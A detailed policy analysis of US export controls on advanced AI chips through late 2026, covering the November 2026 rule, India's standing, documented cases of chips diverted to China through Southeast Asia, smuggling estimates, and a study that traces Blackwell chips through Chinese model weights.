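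American officials cannot inspect a warehouse in Mumbai without cooperation from India. Their main power over a foreign reseller is to cut off its future supplies. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it may add foreign companies to the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them, if they help others evade the rule. It may also act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or requiring more licences for chips. Such penalties would hurt an Indian firm with a growing data centre business much more than a shell company set up for a single shipment, which has almost nothing to lose.

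### The headquarters test

The first controls, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could therefore have a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia buy them. The headquarters test ended this workaround on 17 November 2023. It requires a licence for sales anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

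The test depends on corporate structure rather than nationality. A company founded in Singapore by Chinese engineers passes if it has no Chinese parent, even if it has some Chinese shareholders. That gives Chinese founders a reason to move their headquarters abroad. But to comply with the new data-centre control, sellers must still check whether anyone in the embargoed countries or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any part of a customer.

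In 2025 it became unclear whether the test still applied to the strongest chips, those classed as 3A090.a. BIS had put the test in section 744.23 of the EAR, where it covered both categories of chip. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for 3A090.a chips to section 742.6, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule. A company that wanted to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could now argue that it needed no licence, because section 744.23 no longer covered H100s and BIS had said it would not enforce the rule that moved them to section 742.6.

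The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading a year later, in guidance of 31 May 2026. It said that the headquarters test still applied because the test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and the decision not to enforce that rule covered only its new requirements. BIS told exporters to continue seeking licences and referred them to the procedure for disclosing their own violations. But it did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had, at least until further notice.

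BIS has the better legal argument. A rule stays in force even if the agency announces that it will not enforce it, and section 742.6 required a licence throughout the period. The other reading would also have the absurd result that a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence for the weaker 3A090.b chips, for which the test had never changed, but not for H100s.

Still, exporters had some reason to be confused, and BIS took a year to clarify the matter. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies affected by the controls, says the status of parts of the AI Diffusion Rule was unclear after May 2025. Confusion would probably help a seller more in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove a wilful violation, than in a civil one, where BIS can impose a penalty without proving intent.

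The November 2026 rule settles the question for future sales because it treats the headquarters test as existing law. It leaves open a related dispute about chips that other companies owned and rented to Chinese customers when BIS did not consider cloud computing an export. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's current statements about the legality of some of those rentals "contestable".

### What a foundry must assume about its customers' chips

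The classification test is easier to apply to an H100, whose specifications Nvidia publishes, than to a new chip that a little-known company has asked a foundry to make. The customer may lie about the chip's performance, and its contract may forbid the foundry from examining the design files. Even with the files, performance can be hard to judge. The foundry may also ship unpackaged dies to another company, which can then combine several of them into a more powerful chip. Huawei took advantage of such weaknesses when it bought TSMC wafers through Sophgo.

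BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. In January 2025 it therefore shifted the burden of proof. When a foundry or an outside packaging company ships a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one, BIS presumes that it is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. Foundries have used 16- and 14-nanometre processes since the mid-2010s, including for phone and car chips, so the presumption covers a huge number of harmless products.

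The 2025 rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **Trusted designer:** BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer has temporary "authorised" status.
- **Foundry's statement:** the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packager's statement:** a packaging company that BIS has approved does the packaging and confirms the same thing.

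For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The chips that BIS worries about most are far above it, with 80 billion transistors in an H100 and 208 billion in a B200. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the area of the silicon by the number of transistors its process fits on a square millimetre. At the density of TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, 30 billion transistors take up about 134 square millimetres, roughly a sixth of the H100's area. The limit applies to all the dies in a package together, so splitting a large design into small dies doesn't avoid the limit if they share a package.

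BIS chose transistor counts because foundries and packagers can check them, but the count measures performance only roughly. A large chip for network equipment might exceed the limit without being much use for AI, and its maker would need BIS either to trust the designer or to grant any licence the shipment required. BIS expected the 2025 rule to produce only 375 extra licence applications a year, presumably because most of the foundries' business comes from designers in countries it considers low-risk.

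Under the November 2026 rule, designers in many countries can no longer use a statement from the foundry or packager to overcome the presumption, and must rely on their own status instead. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean trade press report, lists these countries as China, Russia and others in the groups that already faced licence requirements, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The restriction applies if either the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in one of them.

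According to 이, the change aims to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit. It should make that harder, because a front company can no longer rely on a low transistor count. The company must persuade American officials that it is a genuine designer, and they consider its ownership, its record of buying advanced chips and its compliance with export controls.

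Honest start-ups face the same examination. A new company in Penang that designs a 10-billion-transistor camera chip has no record to show, and it can't use the temporary status under the 2025 criteria. That status is only for designers headquartered in Taiwan or in two groups of countries that BIS considers low-risk, and none of the five newly affected countries is in either group. Unless the company is approved, the foundry has to treat the camera chip as an advanced AI chip and would normally need a licence to send it to Malaysia. A company with a Chinese parent cannot be approved.

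An Indian designer is much better placed. India is not on the list of affected countries, so TSMC can package an Indian company's 10-billion-transistor chip, confirm the count and ship it without a licence. For a larger chip, the Indian company would need to be a trusted designer. India belongs to one of the two country groups whose companies can have authorised status, but under the 2025 text, a designer has that status after 13 April 2026 only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after applying. The 33 designers that BIS approved at the start included Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek but no Indian company.

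Foundries and packagers could also lose some business because of the change. 이 reports that the designers who relied on the statements were mostly small and medium-sized companies without approved status, and that six of the 24 approved packagers, including Samsung, are South Korean, but gives no estimate of lost orders. No Indian company is on the packagers' list, so a packaging plant in India can't vouch for any chip, even an Indian designer's, until BIS approves the plant.

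## How the United States sorts destinations, and where India stands

A seller can ship a server with eight H100s to an independent Indian company without a licence, but since November 2026 it has needed one to ship the same server to a similar company in Malaysia. BIS keeps a standing list that sorts countries, and it also writes separate country rules that apply only to chips. India has done better on the standing list than in some of the chip rules.

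### The country groups

BIS's standing list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* of the EAR, puts countries into lettered groups. Group A contains members of the international arrangements that control sensitive exports, plus some other favoured countries. Group B is a long list of countries, from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe, that qualify for some ordinary exemptions. Group D contains countries of concern to the US government, with a column for each reason: national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missiles (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5). Group E is Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. A country can be in several groups. Israel, for example, is in A, B and D.

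A country's group matters only when a rule refers to it. A seller needs a licence to export advanced chips to a destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5. BIS introduced that requirement in 2023, the AI Diffusion Rule replaced it, and the November 2026 rule restored it, according to Morrison Foerster. The requirement covers China and Russia, but also Vietnam (D:1) and Saudi Arabia (D:4), which are not under an arms embargo. The 2023 version exempted countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, the columns for favoured trading partners, so it did not apply to Israel.

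Countries can move between groups as their relations with Washington change. By August 2026 the United Arab Emirates was in group A and no longer in group D, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar were still in D. Going by the lists alone, buyers in Saudi Arabia still need a chip licence because of their location, but buyers in the Emirates no longer do.

India has no entry in group D and four in group A. It belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods (A:1), the Missile Technology Control Regime (A:2) and the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons (A:3). It is also in A:5. It is missing from A:4 because it isn't a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

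BIS's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) put India in A:5 in August 2018, making it the 37th country in that group (The Wire, 2018). BIS cited India's new memberships of the control arrangements and its status as a "Major Defense Partner", which the United States had recognised in 2016 to help India modernise its forces with American equipment.

The main benefit of A:5 is wider use of the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, which lets exporters ship many sensitive goods without an individual licence if the recipient first accepts certain conditions in writing. The exception matters a lot for aerospace parts but much less for AI chips, because sellers don't need an exception when a sale requires no licence. A:5 is mostly a sign of trust, which officials writing each new chip rule can consider or ignore.

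### The AI Diffusion Rule and India's place in it

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for some countries and companies. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while allowing large clusters of chips to go to places willing to accept security conditions. Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025.

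The rule created three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven countries in western and northern Europe. Companies based in these countries could have bought chips almost freely for use in any of them. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, for which BIS would normally refuse a licence. India was in the middle tier with well over a hundred others, including Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. Being in A:5 did not put India in the top tier, and about half of the countries in that group were in the same position.

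Buyers in the middle tier would have had four ways to get chips. The table converts the rule's limits from TPP to H100 equivalents.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Most companies outside the bottom tier | About 1,700 H100s per company per year, with no licence and no effect on the national quota |
| National quota | Buyers with an ordinary licence | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025–2027, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with Washington |
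| National approval | Approved companies based outside the bottom tier | About 320,000 H100s per company in each country by the end of 2027 |
| Universal approval | Approved companies based in the United States or a partner country | 7% of the company's AI computing in any one middle-tier country, and 25% in all of them together |

India's basic quota was 790 million TPP over three years. In GB200 racks, that is about 20,000 chips, or less than 5% of the number in the one-gigawatt campus described earlier. The quota would have been enough for the Indian government's programme for researchers and start-ups, for which the government announced about 18,700 processors that same month, but it was far too small for a business that sells computing power to the world.

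India could still have imported more chips than its quota, however. An approved Indian company could have bought about six times the quota by itself, enough for nearly a third of a one-gigawatt campus. Amazon or Microsoft could also have built there under universal approval. India could have had a large industry, but American officials would have had to approve each big company in it and could have set conditions on security and customers. American cloud companies would also have had an advantage over Indian ones, because their limits grew with their worldwide business.

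The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry body, expected little effect at first but warned that the limits could delay or shrink the largest data centres. The Indian government raised the matter in trade talks. In May 2025 Reuters reported that India had asked for the same access to American AI and semiconductor technology as Australia, Britain and Japan.

### Why Washington dropped it

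American companies objected at least as strongly. Nvidia called the rule misguided and complained that the outgoing administration had drafted its more than 200 pages in secret. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the security conditions but wanted the quotas removed. He named India among the friendly countries in the middle tier and warned that customers in those countries would turn to China if they could not count on American supply.

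Smith's warning was weak as a forecast for the next few years, because Huawei makes far too few chips to have filled the gap. It was stronger as a point about planning, because an Indian company deciding in 2025 where to build in 2028 needs to know whether it will be able to buy chips, and that is hard to predict when officials in Washington can revise the quota.

When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it gave reasons similar to the industry's. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. Morrison Foerster links the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement, but companies waited eighteen months for one.

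The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the EAR, unenforced, until the November 2026 rule removed it. Sellers to ordinary Indian buyers therefore no longer depend on a promise not to enforce it.

Quotas would have given governments their own reason to look for smugglers. If a country could import only 50,000 H100s, every chip that a smuggler bought there would be one that an honest local company couldn't have. The present rules give India no such reason. But small orders would not have counted towards the quota, so a smuggler with ten convincing front companies could have bought 17,000 H100s a year without a licence and without using any of India's quota.

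### Selling H200s to China directly

The case-by-case review of sales to China that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026 is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800, is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is only just below them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, which suggests that officials had it in mind when they set the limits. The B200's bandwidth of 8,000 would rule it out even without the TPP limit.

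A qualifying chip still needs a licence, and the exporter must meet conditions set out in the Federal Register. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, so Nvidia can send them at most one H200 for every two it supplies at home. Making the chips for China must not take foundry capacity away from American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to avoid giving remote access to people the rules exclude. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave, to confirm that they are no more powerful than the seller claims.

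The testing condition also helps the government collect money. In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would take 25% of these sales, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, so a chip that must be tested in an American laboratory before going to China is first an import. On 14 January 2026, the day before the licensing change took effect, the President put a 25% tariff on a narrow range of chips that includes the H200. He exempted chips for American data centres, among other uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. An importer could still argue in court that the tariff is in effect an export tax.

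Direct sales should reduce the diversion of H200s, because a Chinese company that can buy them lawfully also gets a warranty, technical support and a reliable delivery date, none of which a smuggler can offer. But the tariff adds $7,500 to a chip priced at $30,000, so a smuggler who can get the chip to Shenzhen for less than $7,500 may still offer a better price. Smuggling could also continue if Chinese companies want more H200s than the cap allows, although Beijing has at times discouraged them from buying American chips at all.

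The new policy still bars Chinese companies from buying Blackwell chips, so the reward for diverting them is as large as before. It also gives no legal access to a military laboratory that would fail the checks on users. Smuggling will probably shift towards the newest chips and the most dangerous customers, so the number of diverted chips could fall more than the risk does.

Lawful sales also make it harder to recognise unlawful ones. Nvidia announced the H200 after the controls had barred the sale of such powerful chips to China, so before 2026 an H200 in a Chinese data centre was good evidence that someone had broken the rules. Now an investigator has to find out whether that chip came in under a licence.

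The January policy covers only China and Macau, so Russian buyers, who have obtained servers through India, still have no lawful way to buy them.

### Licences for five more countries

Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also applies to transfers within these countries, so one Malaysian company needs a licence to sell servers containing these chips to another.

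Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor would need one. Companies from allied countries are not exempt, so a Japanese company would also need a licence for chips in Johor. An Indian company would need one for chips in a data centre in Singapore. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the new rule gives American cloud companies an advantage in the countries it covers, but it covers far fewer countries.

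The Commerce Secretary can add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Besides import restrictions and new chip licences, the rule threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with a lower status in the export control system. For India, that could mean losing its place in A:5. Because the loss would affect defence and aerospace companies that have never handled an AI chip, the Indian government has a reason to care about what a few small chip dealers do.

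The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to announce that others wrote its rule, which suggests that BIS was not the main force behind it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the text.

The standing country groups are a poor guide to who ended up where, as a few examples show.

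| Destination | Main country groups | Tier in the AI Diffusion Rule | Chip licence required because of location, since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A:5 | Top | No |
| India | A:5 | Middle | No |
| Singapore | A:6 | Middle | Yes |
| Brazil | A:2, A:4 | Middle | Yes |
| Malaysia | B only | Middle | Yes |
| Vietnam | D:1 | Middle | Yes |
| China | D:5 | Bottom | Yes |

### Why these five, and why not India

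The official reason is the risk that chips will be diverted. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes in one place that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and in another, considerably more strongly, that the risk is "unacceptable". Neither phrase defines how much diversion would be too much.

Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) reported a more specific explanation from Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. He thinks Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia are on the list because they acted as transshipment networks. The timing is consistent with his view, as BIS released the rule days after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies doing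 so.

Fedasiuk's explanation does not account for Brazil, which is far from the trade routes between Taiwan, Malaysia and China. Brazil's data centres are a more likely reason for its place on the list. The country is among the developing countries that attract the most data-centre investment, and in December 2025 TikTok announced a project of more than 200 billion reais in the north-eastern state of Ceará. American officials may have wanted to control the supply of chips before Chinese customers filled the new buildings. If this guess is right, a country can be listed because of how its data centres might be used, even if it has no record of smuggling.

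By that standard, India could easily have been a sixth name. It is building quickly, and its companies have already re-exported servers with Nvidia chips. But the known shipments went to Russia, and Washington wrote the rule mainly with China in mind. Chinese technology companies also have a much smaller presence in India than in Malaysia or Singapore, partly because India has restricted Chinese investment since 2020. India has also been negotiating closer technology ties with the United States, and American officials may not have wanted to disrupt those talks. How much each reason mattered is hard to judge from outside.

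Because India is not on the list, an ordinary Indian buyer doesn't have to apply for a licence and wait for it, as a competitor in Kuala Lumpur does. Most other countries are also off the list, so this is not a special favour to India. Nor does it clear the Indian dealers who sold to Russia, or exempt Indian data centres from the new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies. India could also be added later. BIS listed Singapore even though it is in group A and has close defence ties with the United States, so A:5 status probably wouldn't protect India if chips began to leak through it to China.

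The rule could itself make such leaks more likely. A Chinese buyer's agent who used to order servers in Malaysia now has a reason to try a country where the seller needs no licence, and India has a big computer trade and plenty of small dealers. Honest investors have the same reason to move. The day after the rule took effect, an article in the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) discussed whether the new curbs would help the AI projects of Mukesh Ambani and Gautam Adani, two of India's richest men, and suggested that India might have an opportunity to become a global data-centre hub. A sudden rise in India's chip imports could therefore reflect either leaks or honest investment, and American officials would have to work out which.

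### The first effects

A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly went further than the rule required. It told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a *Straits Times* article carrying Reuters' account of a *Financial Times* report. Dell and Supermicro, which build such servers, then told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The report's three sources left it unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply, or longer.

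The rule doesn't ban these sales, but Nvidia has good reason to be cautious. It risks penalties if it ships to the wrong customer, and it loses little by delaying an order while other buyers are waiting for the same chips. Some of the delayed servers could go to India, but it is too early to tell from trade figures whether any have.

Four governments had responded by then, and none openly defied Washington. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with it to get round other countries' laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Singapore was also asking American officials for details and talking to affected companies. Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine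 companies, especially data centres, more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the likely effects on investment.

On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs officials whether chips brought into the country had been re-exported and, if so, whether that was legal. The government had to check this after the country had imported billions of dollars' worth of chips, so it probably had not been tracking them closely. India may be no better informed about its own imports, but no one has yet pressed it as hard to account for them.

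These governments have a lot of investment at stake. Wen (2026) wrote in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that part of the region's appeal was its professed neutrality, which allowed American computing power to meet Chinese demand there. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, also links the boom in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese tenants and expects Chinese AI companies and the projects' financiers to lose from the rule. In the United States, by contrast, the big cloud companies lead construction, using their own cash, bonds and private credit. A Malaysian developer who borrowed against rent from a Chinese company now needs a licence for the chips and may lose the tenant.

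American companies in the region are also unsure where they stand. Ang reported that Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out the day after the announcement that the rule was still interim. The rule could also become tighter, because members of Congress are trying to add several more export control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Wen.

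## How restricted chips are diverted through third countries

Restricted chips often reach China through countries that sellers can lawfully ship to. Until late 2026, these were frequently Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Most public information about the trade comes from American and Singaporean prosecutions, press investigations and customs data, and courts have tested only a small part of this information.

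### The usual pattern and who could notice it

A typical diversion starts when a company in a permitted country orders servers. The buyer claims that it will use the servers itself, or doesn't say who will. Once they arrive, someone sends them on, usually through a broker who already has a Chinese customer. In a case from March 2026, the Justice Department alleges that three people ordered servers in the names of companies in Thailand when the real destination was China.

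The seller has the best chance of noticing diversion, because it knows how much the customer is ordering and can ask where the servers will go. A few thousand AI servers need a building with tens of megawatts of power, so a customer that neither owns nor rents one is unlikely to be the real user. But sales staff have little reason to ask awkward questions about a large order. Nvidia is further from the final buyer when another company builds the server, although it does inspect some sites. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials had found gaps in Nvidia's checks.

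Banks may also notice signs of diversion. Prosecutors traced $3.89 million in wire payments from China to Janford Realtor, a Florida company that dealt in Nvidia chips despite its real estate name (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Freight companies and customs officers in the transit country handle the goods but depend on the paperwork. Customs officers also generally pay more attention to goods entering a country than to goods leaving it.

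Once chips have been diverted, few people are both able and willing to report it. Reselling the chips isn't illegal in China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, so Chinese officials have no reason to intervene. An American inspector who visits the permitted country may arrive after the chips have gone.

### The Super Micro prosecution

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three men directed a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and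 that this company secretly sent many of them to China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of the purchases. Prosecutors give a firm figure for servers that reached China only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth arrived there. Epoch AI quotes a passage of the indictment stating that "most" of the servers went to China. It converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s.

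The Justice Department alleges that the defendants put thousands of non-working replica servers in the buyer's warehouses to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff during an August 2025 audit, and later reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. According to the department, the real servers had already left for China. If the allegation is true, counting servers at the buyer's address is weak evidence that they haven't been diverted.

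A simpler check of the buyer's facilities might have worked earlier, since the indictment alleges that the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to this buyer long before the indictment.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He admitted three conspiracy counts and obstruction of justice (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial is due in March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did.

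Super Micro is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators, according to StratNews Global. Patel reported that the company has since received a grand jury subpoena, which is a demand for evidence, not an accusation.

### Megaspeed and Aperia

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is suspected of diverting chips to China because it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. They could be in China, but they could also be in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't count, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed appears to be a different company from the buyer in the Super Micro case.

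C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, puts Megaspeed's imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion and reports that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed denies passing chips to Chinese firms. It also rents out computing power, which could be lawful even for Chinese customers, so ties to China alone don't show that any chips went there.

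Jagran's *एनवीडिया विवाद* (2026), a Hindi summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation, reports that Li Ming, a Chinese national, was closely involved in Megaspeed's operations, according to people familiar with the matter. In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged Li and others with fraud, though the charges did not name Megaspeed. They allege that Li told an American supplier that servers were for his own Singapore company, and that the servers then went to Malaysia and on to an unidentified place. Epoch AI attributes about 5,600 H100s, worth $140 million, to this case. Li is on bail.

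The alleged offence is lying to a supplier, so a Singapore court can try the case without enforcing American export law. Other hub countries could do the same if their prosecutors were willing.

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre had H800, H100 and H200 chips, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* (2026). A Chinese company founded by Alice Huang, who was also a director of Megaspeed, had allegedly obtained them. The report connected the servers to Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company and official Nvidia cloud partner. In an earlier list of alleged diversions, Epoch AI had attributed about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million, to Aperia.

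The chip types alone don't prove a violation, because Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s to China until October 2023, and the others may have arrived under licence since January 2026. But if Bloomberg's account is right, a customer being an official Nvidia partner does little to guarantee that it won't divert chips.

### Buyers inside the United States

A diversion can also start with a domestic sale. ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found Nvidia chips had gone to Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia. The headquarters test applies to sales outside the United States, so it doesn't stop Nvidia or a server maker from selling to such a company there. The usual licence checks apply only if the company later ships the chips abroad.

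CBS News therefore found an opportunity for diversion, since a lease or sale to a Southeast Asian firm doesn't show that the chips reached China or that anyone broke the law. Dennis reported on a separate case in which prosecutors allege that servers worth $300 million went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China. The charges, announced in October 2026, are against people connected with Earthmade Computer, a Californian reseller.

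The dollar values in such cases can mislead because they may include shipments that never arrived. The case of Hao Global, a Texas company, is often put at $160 million, but that figure includes attempted exports. Epoch AI, relying on the plea deal, counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China. At roughly $25,000 per chip, the price in Epoch AI's other cases, those would be worth about $44 million.

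### How many chips reach China

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced the first detailed estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China. It put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk later extended the estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI made its own in April 2026.

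The table gives all three in H100 equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. CNAS's figure in the table is lower than its chip count because CNAS assumed that many of the chips were older A100s.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS's | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

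Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips by first adding up publicly alleged diversions, which come to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered cases. For example, if investigators find a quarter of the trade, the true amount is four times what they found. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100 equivalents.

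The other method started with sellers inside China, where journalists had found dozens offering restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of sellers by the amount each might handle in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass them, which gave a total of about 700,000. The two results are encouragingly close, although both methods draw on press investigations.

The weak point in these estimates is the assumed share of smuggling that investigators discover. Epoch AI puts this share between 10% and 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and no one has a good way to narrow the range. ChinaTalk's estimate provides little independent support because it builds on CNAS's, and Epoch AI also took much of its method for counting sellers from CNAS.

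In September 2026, Epoch AI found a gap in customs data: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Exporters would produce such a gap if they hid shipments' destination from Malaysian customs, but differences in bookkeeping might too, for instance if Malaysian-made servers passed through Hong Kong and each country recorded the trade differently. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia but doesn't prove it.

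Based on Epoch AI's figures, China's lawful and domestic supply through 2025 was about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Smuggling would therefore account for about a fifth of China's total compute at the bottom of Epoch AI's range of smuggling estimates, a third at the median and more than half at the top. Huawei is expected to produce about 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, more than the median estimate for all smuggling to the end of 2025.

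Price helps explain the demand for smuggled chips. China lawfully imported nearly $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025, but their combined computing power equaled only about 220,000 H100s, at roughly $80,000 per H100 equivalent. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about $18,000 per H100 equivalent at the manufacturer's price. Even if smugglers doubled that price, a Chinese developer would get far more computing for its money than by buying H20s. This comparison understates the H20's value for running models, because the chip has fast memory.

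Smuggled chips make up a far larger share of China's AI compute than of the world's, and their share of China's is what matters for the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they make up about 3% of the world's AI compute. Given that figure, Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (2026), is roughly fair for its own sales.

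Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips to China (Sruti, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Admits Computers With Company's Chips Are Being Smuggled*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Nvidia's distributors can no longer plausibly treat diversion as a rumour, although the testimony doesn't make the estimates more precise.

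### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Evidence also comes from the AI models themselves. In November 2026 the research group Unemployment Labs examined models that Chinese companies had published for anyone to download. Its paper *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) reports that six of them, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, carry numerical patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. No one has reported that the US government licensed any exports of those chips to China.

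The method relies on the random numbers that software fills a model with before training. The software generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. A GPU divides this work among many parallel threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement of numbers on a different type of chip. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. The researchers searched for the combination of seed and thread count that best reproduced those traces. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the whole finding depends on the inferred thread count.

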